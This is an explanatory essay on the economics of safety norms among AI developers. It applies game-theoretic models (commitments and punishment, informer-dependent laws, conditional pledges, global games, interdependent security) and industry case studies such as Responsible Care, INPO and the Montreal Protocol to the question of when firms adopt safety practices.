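Developers that refuse to commit prevail when the risk of a setback is low and unsafe work earns more. At intermediate risks, the developers that commit and punish prevail. At high risks, most developers work safely without any agreement. Han and colleagues varied how much punishment hurt the punished developer and the punisher. At a risk of 0.6, within the dilemma zone, allowing commitments reduced unsafe work in most of the cases they tested. When punishing hurt the punisher a lot, however, some developers made the commitment and broke it.

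They also replaced the punishing rival with an institution outside the race, such as the European Union or the United Nations. The pattern was similar, in that penalising all unsafe work suppressed low-risk development but penalising only broken commitments did not. Halving the penalty reduced over-regulation but also made it less effective where safety needed support. The model assumes that the institution will punish, and leaves out its costs and who would fund it.

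Letting firms refuse is harder to defend when outsiders bear the risk. Two developers could both refuse because fast work suits them, and the public would have no say. Penalties for broken promises also give a firm a reason to promise little, or to word its promises so vaguely that nobody can show it broke them.

### Laws that lose their informers

A state can apply its penalties to everyone, but it rarely sees everything that firms do. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) models a law whose enforcement depends partly on private informers. People choose how far to take a harmful behaviour, such as evading tax or making shoddy products, and then deal with a randomly chosen partner. They do better if the partner behaves as they do. The law limits the behaviour, and anyone caught exceeding the limit pays a fine and must then comply.

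A law-abiding person has reason to report a partner who breaks the law, because reporting brings the partner's behaviour closer to their own and reduces the harm. Acemoglu and Jackson find that a law far stricter than current behaviour can backfire, because it turns most people into law-breakers and leaves few informers. Heavier fines restrain people who obey the law but lead those who still break it to go further.

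A simpler example with invented numbers shows why the order of laws can matter. Suppose the fine is 10 and inspectors catch a tenth of violators. Each violator they miss deals with one other firm, which reports the violation if it obeys the law itself. If 40 per cent of firms are expected to comply, a violator can expect to pay 4.6 on average. Every firm will then obey a mild law that costs 3 to follow, but none will obey a strict one that costs 6. If the mild law comes first and firms learn to expect full compliance, the expected fine rises to 10, and obeying the strict law becomes cheaper than breaking it. Acemoglu and Jackson likewise conclude that tightening a law gradually can work better than imposing a strict one at once.

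In AI development, the people reporting violations would mostly be employees, business partners and rivals. If few developers already complied with a testing law, few rivals would be willing to report violations, though an employee might still do so.

### A safety floor that lowers safety

A law can also fail even when everyone obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as health care. The developer moves first. Revenue increases with the product's performance and safety, and the two companies share it, but each pays for its own improvements. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety.

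In their main example, the companies split the revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in 1, and adding *x* units costs *x*². Without a law, each company adds 0.25, so the product has a safety level of 0.5. If a law makes the specialist responsible for reaching 0.4, the developer can stop spending on safety and leave the specialist to supply all 0.4. The developer's net return from safety rises from 0.1875 (half of 0.5, minus 0.25²) to 0.2 (half of 0.4), but the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. By the same arithmetic, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would be without a law.

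Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs like these, some weak floor on the specialist alone will backfire whenever both companies would otherwise spend on performance and safety. In their model, a floor on the developer alone never backfires. Well-chosen floors on both can help everyone. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product 1, safety doubles and each company's net return from it rises to 0.25. Both companies would have preferred to spend more on safety, but neither could rely on the other to do its part.

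The two companies are supplier and customer, so the model does not show that a weak law would undermine a norm among rival developers. It also assumes that buyers pay more for safer products. But it suggests that if safety rules apply only to the companies that deploy AI systems, the developers that supply them may do less about safety.

### Evidence from three industries

The American chemical industry adopted a safety norm with almost no sanctions. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme, Responsible Care, and made joining it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. At first they reported their own progress, with no outside audits.

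*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, from 1987 to 1996. Members were on average dirtier than other firms in their sectors, and they improved more slowly after the programme began. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that participation increased toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants. Firms were not assigned to the programme at random, so members may have differed in ways that neither study measured. The results still count heavily against the idea that a shared pledge is enough. They fit a simpler explanation, that polluting firms had the most to gain from looking responsible and the programme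 let them do so with little effort.

Nuclear operators built stronger peer pressure through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the inspection body they set up after the Three Mile Island accident. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) is a case study of the institute based largely on interviews and industry documents. Inspectors regularly visited and rated every plant. The institute kept the ratings from the public, but its president disclosed them to the heads of all the operating companies at a private annual meeting. An executive with a poor rating had to face peers whose businesses could be ruined by an accident at his plant. Those peers could put pressure on him without starting a boycott or paying for their own investigation.

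Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per plant in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Every American nuclear operator belonged to the institute, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and federal regulation tightened over the same period. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute relied on the regulator's willingness to act to give its own pressure more force. The institute criticised the plant's management for years without securing lasting improvement. The federal regulator closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then put pressure on the company's board, and the company's top executives left.

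The Montreal Protocol of 1987 applied sanctions to countries. Its members agreed to cut their use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer and to restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join. Each new member increased the trade that outsiders would lose, so joining became more attractive as membership grew. A trade ban by a handful of countries would have had little effect, and the treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. It came into force in 1989, and every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009.

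In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett (2003) argues that the trade restrictions turned a free-rider problem into one in which each country wanted to join if enough others did. That fits the spread of membership, but other factors also encouraged countries to join. Chemical companies developed substitutes, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Few countries stayed outside for long, so there is little evidence of what the trade measures could have achieved alone.

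### Adopting in name only

Many members of Responsible Care seem to have adopted the norm nominally, declaring it without bearing the cost of following it. Models in which firms either follow a norm or skip it leave out this choice. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models something close to this in health care. In one example, doctors can use software that writes up their notes just to save time on paperwork. The larger gains come only when enough doctors also reorganise their appointments around the software, so that booking systems and staff adapt.

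Doctors in the model can adopt genuinely, adopt partially or refuse. Partial adoption has a low cost, which its benefits cover. Genuine adoption costs more and brings an extra benefit only if overall adoption is high enough, with each partial adopter counting as a fraction of a genuine one. Doctors gradually copy whichever choice is doing better. Universal partial adoption and universal genuine adoption can then both be stable equilibria. The tipping point is the share of genuine adopters at which the extra benefit makes up for the higher cost and any direct benefit that genuine adopters give up.

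The same structure can describe a safety norm that requires testing. Suppose a firm earns 2 in goodwill by declaring the norm, whether or not it tests. Real testing costs 5, a token effort costs 1, and firms that really test gain another 6 if nearly all the others do too.

| Choice | Payoff if the others adopt nominally | Payoff if the others adopt genuinely |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt genuinely | −3 | 3 |
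| Adopt nominally | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The best response to others' adoption is to match it, whether it is nominal or genuine. Refusal is never the best response. Counting declarations would show 100 per cent adoption in either equilibrium, so Ercole proposes measuring how much adoption contributes to the collective benefit.

The good equilibrium exists because only genuine adopters receive the benefit of 6. This makes sense for doctors, who must reorganise their work to benefit from a reorganised clinic, but it is less certain for firms. If customers can't tell real testing from token testing, nominal adopters also benefit from the industry's improved reputation. When the others tested properly, a nominal adopter would then earn 7 and a genuine one 3, so firms would abandon genuine testing. Ercole has not fitted the model to data, even for health care.

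He also studies the use of temporary subsidies, rather than penalties, to encourage genuine adoption. In his model, the cost of genuine adoption falls while adoption is above the level at which the clinic starts to reorganise, and it does not rise again afterwards. Adoption can therefore last after the subsidy ends, if the subsidy runs for long enough. A shorter subsidy fails but leaves the cost lower for the next attempt. Repeated failures can still do net harm if doctors lose faith in promised rewards faster than the cost falls.

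Sanctions against firms that refuse do not deter nominal adoption. In the example, a penalty of 4 for refusing leaves the payoff from nominal adoption at 1 and from genuine adoption at −3, so firms still make only a token effort. Suppose audits also reduce the payoff from nominal adoption by an average of 5, to −4. With both penalties, genuine adoption is the best choice even for the first firm to try it, and once nearly all firms have followed, the state or trade body could withdraw both. With audits alone, firms would do best to refuse openly, so declared adoption would drop from 100 per cent to zero, with hardly any change in the amount of testing.

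## What firms expect of one another

Penalties change what a firm gains by following a norm. A firm's choice also depends on what it expects of its rivals, and those expectations can change even when costs and penalties stay the same.

### Two kinds of expectation

In her account of norms, Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes two kinds of belief. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others will do, for example that most developers will run a month of outside tests before each release. A normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do, for example that most developers think every developer should run those tests. Bicchieri claims that a norm rests on a conditional preference, meaning that people prefer to follow it provided they hold both expectations about a large enough share of the group. The share required varies from person to person, so her account also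 has thresholds.

A normative expectation is a firm's belief about what other firms think is right, as distinct from its own opinion. Managers may think testing is right and still believe their rivals consider it a waste of time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, often only the belief about other people's opinions affects behaviour.

Bicchieri argues that an established norm turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, because people who hold both expectations would rather conform than take advantage of those who do. Customers changed the game in the same way in the example of firms A and B. The norm can still collapse. The Encyclopedia describes an honest community that a large group of thieves joins. People stop expecting honesty from one another and then stop being honest, even if none of them has changed their mind about stealing.

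The evidence that would persuade a firm to adopt a norm depends on which expectation is missing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said American developers could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". This is an empirical expectation, about what Chinese developers will do, so changing it would take evidence that they had paused, not just that they privately favoured a pause.

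### Opinions that nobody hears

Researchers once asked landlords whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what the others think.

One cause is that people hide their views, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he uses it to explain why some major revolutions took everyone by surprise. People who dislike their government tend to conceal it while the opposition looks weak, so a government can seem unshakeable and then lose its support after the opposition appears to grow slightly. The revolution looks inevitable in hindsight because it exposes hidden conflicts.

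Gavrilets (2020), in *The dynamics of injunctive social norms*, adds people's hidden views of a norm to a threshold model. Each person privately values following the norm to some degree and expects those who follow it to disapprove of anyone who breaks it. A person complies if the private value exceeds *b* − *κp*, where *b* is the material gain from breaking the norm, *p* is the share of people believed to follow it, and *κ* is the cost of disapproval when everyone follows it. Gavrilets finds that compliance can stay high when few people value the norm and low when most do.

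Suppose breaking a norm saves each firm 10, and the private value firms place on following it is spread evenly from 0 to 8. No firm would follow the norm for its own sake. Suppose also that a violator's loss from disapproval rises in proportion to the share of firms following the norm, reaching 16 when all the others do. The tipping point is then 25 per cent, and above it adoption grows until every firm follows the norm.

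Now suppose that no firm follows the norm, but 60 per cent of them would privately disapprove of a violator. Each firm sees all the others violating the norm and concludes that none would disapprove. A trade body then publishes an anonymous survey of their views. Firms learn that disapproval would offset 9.6 of the saving from a violation, leaving only 0.4, and 95 per cent of them decide to follow the norm. Neither costs nor firms' private views have changed.

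If the survey had found only 20 per cent disapproving, 15 per cent of firms would have followed the norm, which is below the tipping share. Once firms went back to judging disapproval by behaviour, adoption would have fallen to 5 per cent and then to zero.

The example assumes that disapproval alone can move a firm. On Bicchieri's account, firms would also need a reason to think their rivals were about to start testing, and a survey of opinions does not give them one. Firms can also falsify their preferences in the other direction, by claiming to care more about safety than they do. Axios notes that AI developers have warned for years that their technology could become extraordinarily dangerous while building an ever larger business on it. A developer might do this because it is insincere, or because it is sincere but under competitive pressure.

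### Risk dominance

Even when firms know one another's opinions, there may be two equilibria. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a criterion for choosing between them. In a game between two identical firms, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher expected payoff for a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to take either action.

In the stag hunt between firms A and B, following the norm was the better choice if the rival was more than 50% likely to follow it, so neither equilibrium was risk-dominant. Suppose a firm that skips while its rival follows gets 2.5 instead of 2. If the rival is equally likely to follow or skip, following is now worth 1.5 on average and skipping 1.75. Skipping is therefore risk-dominant, although both firms would get 3 if both followed and only 1 if both skipped.

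When the firms differ, following the norm is risk-dominant if the minimum levels of confidence that each needs in the other add up to less than 100 per cent. For example, A might need a 30 per cent chance that B will follow, and B a 60 per cent chance that A will. A firm that is easy to persuade can therefore make up for a more cautious rival.

### How small differences in information select an outcome

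*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) provides a reason why firms might act on risk dominance, which is otherwise only a criterion. The paper covers games in which players do not know the payoffs exactly and each has slightly different private information about them. In games with two players and two actions, rational players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as these differences shrink towards zero.

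Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, extend the argument to many players. In their main example, applied here to a safety norm, each firm that adopts the norm gains *ax* − *c* compared with skipping it, where *x* is the share of firms that adopt, *c* is the cost of the practice and *a* is the benefit when everyone adopts. The simplest stigma example had the same form, so the tipping share is again the cost divided by the maximum benefit, *c*/*a*.

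Let *a* be 10, and suppose each firm makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *c*, with nothing else to go on.

- A firm that estimates the cost at more than 10 skips the norm whatever the others do.
- A firm that estimates it at exactly 10 thinks that about half of its rivals have higher estimates and will skip. It can count on no more than half of them adopting, which brings in 5 at most, so it skips too. So do firms with estimates just below 10.
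- Firms with slightly lower estimates can work this out, and they too can count on no more than about half of their rivals. The reasoning repeats down to an estimate of 5.
- From the other end, a firm that estimates the cost at less than 0 adopts regardless. A firm with an estimate of 0 can count on at least half of the others, so it adopts as well, and the reasoning repeats up to 5.

The only remaining outcome is that firms adopt if they estimate the cost at less than 5 and don't adopt if they estimate it at more, however small their estimation errors are. Morris and Shin show that the cutoff is the same for two players as for very many.

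They also offer a shortcut that gives the same answer. A firm whose estimate is right at the cutoff can't tell how that estimate ranks against its rivals', so it should treat every adoption share as equally likely. The average share is then one half and adoption is worth *a*/2 − *c*, so the firm adopts only if *a*/2 exceeds *c*, that is, if the tipping share is below one half. The norm succeeds at a cost of 3 but fails at a cost of 6, even though at that higher cost every firm would still be better off by 4 if they all adopted it.

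This is a reason to worry about stigma against firms that publish alarming test results. In the earlier example, that stigma raised the tipping share from 30 to 53 per cent, so private information would now lead firms to the equilibrium in which nobody publishes.

The one-half rule depends on the benefit growing in proportion to adoption. Suppose instead that adopters get the full benefit of 10 once 70 per cent of firms have adopted, and nothing before that. The tipping share is then 70 per cent at any cost between 0 and 10. The benefit averages 3 over every possible share, so firms adopt if the cost is below 3, even though the tipping share is well above one half.

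Adoption in this model still changes abruptly. If firms' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the benefit is again 10*x*, 98 per cent of firms adopt when the true cost is 4, half when it is 5, and 2 per cent when it is 6. But there is no hysteresis. If the cost falls from 6 back to 4, adoption returns to 98 per cent, because firms base their decisions on their estimates and ignore what the industry did last year.

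The argument holds only if there is some chance, however remote, that the norm pays for itself and some chance that it never does, and if every firm trusts its rivals to reason through the same steps. The shortcut is less demanding because a firm only has to estimate the cost and admit that it cannot predict what the others will do.

### When public information brings back several outcomes

Firms rarely rely only on private estimates. They read the same reports, and each knows that the others have read them. Morris and Shin show that one outcome remains only if such public information is imprecise enough compared with private information. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the private errors and *τ* that of the public estimate, both as fractions of *a*. There is a single equilibrium if

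(*σ*²/*τ*⁴) × (*σ*² + *τ*²)/(*σ*² + 2*τ*²) ≤ 2π

When the left-hand side is above 2π (about 6.3), there are several equilibria for at least some values of the public estimate. With *σ* at 0.05 and *τ* at 0.2, it is 0.8. Halving *τ* to 0.1 raises it to 13.9, so several equilibria can return, even though each firm's private estimate is still twice as accurate as the public one.

When firms have only private estimates of the cost of adoption, each is unsure how its estimate ranks among its rivals'. If there is also a reliable public figure, a firm whose own estimate is slightly higher can be fairly confident that most rivals have lower estimates. It no longer regards every adoption share as equally likely, so expectations of high or low adoption can again be self-fulfilling. Last year's adoption figures can have the same effect if they reveal what the industry as a whole believed about the cost,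 so an industry that publishes them may be closer to the models with hysteresis.

Public information also has a disproportionate effect where only one equilibrium exists. With *σ* at 0.05 and *τ* at 0.2, a firm that cared only about its own cost would give the public estimate a weight of about 6 per cent. When both estimates are near the cutoff, a public estimate lower by 1 would offset a private estimate higher by 0.06. If the firm also considers that its rivals have seen the public estimate, the same reduction offsets about 0.65, ten times as much. Morris and Shin call this the publicity multiplier.

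Michael Chwe studied the price of television advertising per viewer. Advertisers pay extra to reach the Super Bowl's huge audience, where each viewer knows that many others are watching. Chwe found that the advertisers who pay this premium sell products that people prefer to buy if others do, such as computers and beer, and not products such as batteries. The evidence is indirect, but it suggests that telling firms something at a joint meeting could change their behaviour more than telling each of them privately.

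### Warnings that rivals do not believe

Much of the information about AI risk is private because each developer tests its own models. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines two competing laboratories that each have a private early-warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

The first result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Because the laboratories fear losing their position in the race, they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. The second result is that selective disclosure makes shared evidence less trusted. A laboratory that wants its rival to slow down has a motive to show only its most alarming evidence, and the rival knows this. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify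 it.

Selective reporting can make a warning much less convincing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new type of model is dangerous. A test raises the alarm for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If a laboratory runs the test once and reports the result whatever it is, an alarm should raise the rival's estimate to 47 per cent. If the rival suspects that the laboratory ran ten independent tests and reported only the worst result, an alarm should raise the estimate to just 15 per cent, because ten tests of a safe model produce at least one alarm about two-thirds of the time. A suspicious rival would doubt the alarm just as much if the laboratory had honestly run only one test, unless the rival could repeat the test.

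A public disaster would leave less room for this kind of doubt, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that it still might not slow the race. In the paper's model, the winner takes nearly everything, so firms that come to see more danger remain under almost the same pressure to deploy first. A limited disaster helps only if it is severe enough to make firms and regulators change the payoffs, for example by imposing liability. A race could suffer from both this pressure and the lack of trust described in the early-warning model.

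In the newsletter *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) describes a model of two firms in which the possible outcomes depend on trust. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, there are equilibria in which the firms stop immediately and others in which they race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Stopping is self-enforcing once each firm can quickly detect that the other has continued.

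### Pledges that depend on other firms

Firms could try to build trust by announcing what they intend to do. But in the stag hunt, even a firm that plans to skip the safety norm earns more if its rival follows it, so the firm would announce that it will follow the norm whatever it plans to do. Morris and Shin show that in games like this, talk alone cannot be both fully honest and enough to secure the best outcome, though it may help somewhat.

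A conditional pledge commits a firm to follow the norm if enough others do. A minimum-participation agreement formalizes this condition by taking effect only when a stated number of parties have signed. The Montreal Protocol was one such agreement.

Suppose five firms are considering a safety norm. Adopting it costs a firm 7 and brings that firm 2 for every firm that adopts, including itself. Firms that don't adopt get nothing. The table compares adopting the norm without an agreement to signing an agreement that takes effect once four firms have signed.

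| Firms that adopt or sign | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each adopter, no agreement | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Payoff to each signatory, minimum of four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Without the agreement, the first firm to adopt risks losing 5. A firm that considered every number of other adopters equally likely would expect to lose 1, so it would not adopt. With the agreement, a firm can never end up worse off by signing, and it gains if at least three others sign. Nobody may sign even then, since a firm that is certain the others will refuse has nothing to gain. But a firm has reason to sign if it sees even a small chance that at least three others will.

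Such an agreement also needs no enforcement once all five firms have adopted, because a firm that openly left would see its payoff fall from 3 to 0. A free-riding problem is harder to solve. Suppose the benefit of 2 per adopter goes to every firm, including those that stay out. If four firms sign, each gets 1 and the fifth gets 8, so every firm would like to be the fifth. Raising the minimum to five signatories removes that temptation, because a single refusal then stops the agreement and leaves every firm with 0. But once the agreement takes effect, any firm that drops out saves 7 and loses only 2, so this agreement also needs penalties.

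Joint action can depend on a condition other than the number of signatories. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI developers, ties it to evaluations of their models for dangerous capabilities.

### Where conditional pledges fail

An agreement's minimum number of signatories can be too high. If each of the five firms is independently 90 per cent likely to sign, an agreement that needs four has a 92 per cent chance of taking effect, and one that needs all five has a 59 per cent chance. A very demanding condition can also suit a firm that does not want the norm. Such a firm can earn goodwill by promising to pause once every developer in the world has paused, while expecting that some never will. This is nominal adoption again, and from outside it looks the same as a sincere promise by a firm that would lose too much by pausing alone.

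Signatories may also break the agreement in secret. Suppose all five firms sign the first version, and the agreement would otherwise last ten years, giving each firm a payoff of 3 a year. A firm that secretly drops the practice saves 7 a year and keeps the full benefit of 10 while its rivals believe it is complying. If the rivals abandon the norm when they find out, the firm gains from cheating only if it stays hidden for more than three years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model of AI firms that agree to pace their research. In the model, the firms' internal systems are ahead of those they have released, and rivals see an advance only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive.

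Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an AI developer has kept its safety commitments, even when they can see its test results. AI companies publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise extra precautions. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that these differ so much between companies that third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one, or to compare what the companies require of themselves. A pledge to act "if the others do" is hard to apply when each firm defines acting differently. Anterola and colleagues propose common thresholds based on expected harm for cyber and biological misuse, and on the observed pace of AI progress for automated AI research.

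Competition law creates a different obstacle because it forbids many agreements in which rivals limit what they sell. A joint promise to delay releases may look like such an agreement, since customers would wait longer for better products. The features that make a conditional pledge work, such as a minimum number of members and mutual monitoring, would also help a price-fixing cartel. Agreements to share safety research or testing methods are easier to defend because they need not restrict sales. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the possibility of legal action deters AI developers from working together on safety, even if their fears are unfounded.

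This legal uncertainty makes signing riskier and can make each firm doubt that its rivals' lawyers will let them sign. Anthropic has called for official guidance on what the law allows. If a regulator published such guidance, each firm would learn that its own lawyers could approve an agreement and that its rivals' lawyers had read the same guidance.

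## When there are only a few firms

The five firms considering a conditional pledge could count one another's signatures. In the large-group models, one firm's choice makes no visible difference. When one of a thousand firms adopts a norm, the adoption share rises by a tenth of a percentage point, compared with 17 points when one of six does. In the smaller group, rivals notice the adoption, and the adopting firm knows that they will. Its choice may also be pivotal, meaning that it decides whether the others adopt the norm.

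### Bags from other airlines

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. The bomb was in a suitcase that came from Malta, and nobody inspected the suitcase when it changed planes at Frankfurt and Heathrow. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, modelled how this kind of risk affects an airline's incentives. An airline can pay to screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it has no time to screen bags that arrive from other airlines.

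In their two-airline example, a crash costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20 per cent chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and a 10 per cent chance of passing one to the other airline. If the other airline screens, an airline's expected cost is 185 if it screens and 200 if it doesn't. If the other airline doesn't screen, those costs are 285 and 280. Each airline therefore screens only if the other does, as in the stag hunt.

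The other airline's carelessness doesn't make an airline's own bags any safer. It makes screening them less valuable, because the plane might explode anyway.

Now suppose that a firm has *k* unprotected rivals, and each has an independent probability *q* of bringing a loss *L* on it. The firm's own operations cause the loss with probability *p* unless it pays *c* for protection. Protection helps only if the firm would have caused the loss itself and no rival causes it, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*)^*k*. The firm therefore protects itself if

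*c* < *pL*(1 − *q*)^*k*

This condition comes from Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the others. In the airline version, a bomb destroys only one plane, so the risk a careless airline poses to others is divided among them. An accident at an AI developer would probably be more like the infection, since a public backlash or a new law could hurt every developer at once. The earlier example of five firms with a shared reputation is this model with *p* equal to *q*.

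The difference matters more as the number of firms grows. Suppose *pL* is 20 and *q* is 0.1. With 60 firms, none of them protected, protection is worth about 18 to an airline but only 0.04 to a firm on the network. Kunreuther and Heal show that, on a network, this value approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms increases.

### Six firms

With the same *pL* and *q*, protection is worth the following amounts to each of six firms:

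| Unprotected rivals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of protection | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 13.1 | 11.8 |

If protection costs 15, a firm adopts it when at most two of its five rivals are unprotected. All six firms adopting is an equilibrium, and so is none adopting.

Suppose three of the six firms have adopted the norm. Each of the other three has two unprotected rivals, so each wants to join. But each adopter has three unprotected rivals, so each would save 0.42 by leaving. If all six acted at once, the adopters would leave and the others would join. Once a fourth firm has joined, the adopters have a reason to stay, so a pledge or contract needs to hold them only until then.

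In a large industry, adopters and non-adopters see practically the same adoption share. In this six-firm case, a non-adopter joins if three firms have adopted, while an adopter stays only if four have, including itself.

When there are only a few firms, each also has a reason to consider how its rivals will respond. Suppose *p* is 0.2, *L* is 100, and two firms have adopted. Becoming the third costs a firm 0.42 more than staying out, but it leads the other three to adopt. The firm's total expected cost then falls from about 42 per period to 15. A firm that expects this response should be willing to adopt third. If the second firm can foresee this, it should be willing to adopt second, and so on back to the first. A firm among a thousand could not reason this way, because its adoption would not bring in the rest.

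The first firm still takes a risk, because it is worse off by 3.19 in every period if nobody follows. Each firm that might go third would also prefer that another firm did. A firm that waits one period while another goes third pays about 35 in that period, compared with 42 if it goes third itself, so all of them may wait.

### When the loss can strike only once

These results depend on the assumption that a firm can suffer the loss only once. If the losses added up, a firm that had suffered one because of a rival would still have as much to lose from its own accident. Protection would always be worth 20, so a firm's choice would not depend on its rivals.

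*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives bankruptcy as an example of a loss that cannot happen twice. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) adds a parameter for intermediate cases, which is 0 if losses add up fully and 1 if a second loss does no further harm. In the six-firm example, the bad equilibrium exists only if this parameter is above about 0.61. At 0.5, protection is worth at least 15.9 to each firm, so every firm would pay 15 for it whatever the others did.

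It is unclear where AI developers would fall on this scale. If one accident led governments to shut down the whole industry, a second would make little difference to the firms. But if the firm that caused an accident paid damages and lost customers to its rivals, each firm would still care a great deal about its own accidents.

Tipping also requires that firms can't fully protect themselves from their rivals. Heal and Kunreuther mention that the Israeli airline El Al screened transferred bags as well as its own. If every airline could do this, screening would become less valuable as other airlines became safer, because there would be less risk to remove. The same is true of vaccination. In these cases the choices are strategic substitutes, and there is only one equilibrium.

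### Critical coalitions

A critical coalition is a set of firms whose adoption makes adopting the best response for every other firm. In the six-firm example, any three firms form one, so an industry body or regulator that wants to reach the good equilibrium can concentrate on any three.

Heal and Kunreuther calculate the cost of paying a coalition's members to adopt, assuming that each expects to be the only firm that does. Each of the three members would then need 3.19, for a total of 9.6, half the cost of paying all six firms. If each were sure that the other two would adopt, it would need only 0.42, and the total would fall to 1.3. A binding agreement among the three could therefore make most of the payment unnecessary.

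Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling Interdependent Risks*, state that the smallest critical coalition is also the cheapest. Their 2004 proof shows only that the cheapest coalition has no unnecessary members, since removing one would save money. A coalition with more members can still be cheaper. Suppose paying a large firm 150 to adopt would lead two small firms to adopt as well. If paying both small firms 25 each would lead the large firm to adopt, the two-firm coalition costs only 50. This can happen in the model if the large firm's own risk is much greater than that of the small firms.

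### Unequal firms

When firms differ, some have much more influence than others. In one of Heal and Kunreuther's examples from 2004, three airlines would each lose 1,000 in an explosion. The third airline has a 30 per cent chance of passing a bomb to each of the other two, while they each have a 10 per cent chance of passing one to any other airline. Screening costs 85 for each of the first two airlines and 200 for the third.

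If no airline screens, the first two can each expect to lose 433 and the third 352. Screening would cost each of the first two 85 but is worth only 63 to each. If the third airline starts to screen, this value rises to 90, so the other two start too. Their costs are then 85, 85 and 200, and all three are better off. Neither of the first two could have started this alone, but they could profitably pay the third to screen.

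They might have to go on paying it. Once the other two screen, the third airline saves exactly 200 by screening, which is also what screening costs. If screening cost slightly more, the airline would have a reason to stop.

*Supermodularity and Tipping* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2006) shows that the smallest critical coalition consists of the firms whose adoption does most to make adoption attractive to others. This result assumes that a given firm's adoption affects all the others equally, regardless of who else has adopted. The firms in the coalition need not be the largest or the most willing to adopt. Among AI developers, a small company with poor controls might matter more than a careful market leader if an accident at the small company would do more damage to the industry.

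### Cascades and entrapment

In a cascade, firms adopt one after another because each new adopter changes the best response of the next. If screening cost the second airline 95 instead of 85, it would not start when the third did, because screening would be worth only 90 to it. The first airline, whose cost is still 85, would start. Screening would then be worth 100 to the second airline, so it would start too.

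In an example from Heal and Kunreuther (2010), one participant can start a cascade in either direction. Ten players each choose between an old and a new practice. The new one gives a player a payoff of 1 for every other player who chooses it. The old one gives the first player 0.91, the second 1.82, and so on up to 9.1 for the tenth. If all of them use the old practice and the tenth player switches, the first player gets a higher payoff by switching too, then the second does, and so on until all have switched. If the tenth switches back, the others follow in reverse order.

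The tenth player will switch back unless something prevents it, because it earns at most 9 from the new practice and 9.1 from the old one. Universal use of the new practice is therefore not quite an equilibrium with these payoffs, although Heal and Kunreuther describe it as one. The other nine prefer the new practice if everyone uses it, yet a single player with slightly different interests can keep them on the old one. A safety norm could fail in the same way if one developer benefits slightly from its absence.

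The economist Avinash Dixit describes a related problem, which he calls entrapment, in which people join a club even though they would all be better off if it didn't exist. Heal and Kunreuther cite Granovetter's description of delinquent boys, most of whom didn't particularly want to steal cars but would have lost status by refusing.

Safety norms can also trap firms. Suppose a safety certificate costs each of six firms 2.5 and brings in no new business, but a firm without one loses 1 for every rival that has one. Once three firms have certificates, the others do better to get them too. Every firm ends up 2.5 worse off than if none had a certificate. The public may still benefit if the certificate requires real precautions.

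### Jumps caused by chance

In the models so far, the first few firms change only because of something outside the model. Three papers from 1993 showed that chance can also start the change: *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, *The Evolution of Conventions* by Young, and *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* by Ellison.

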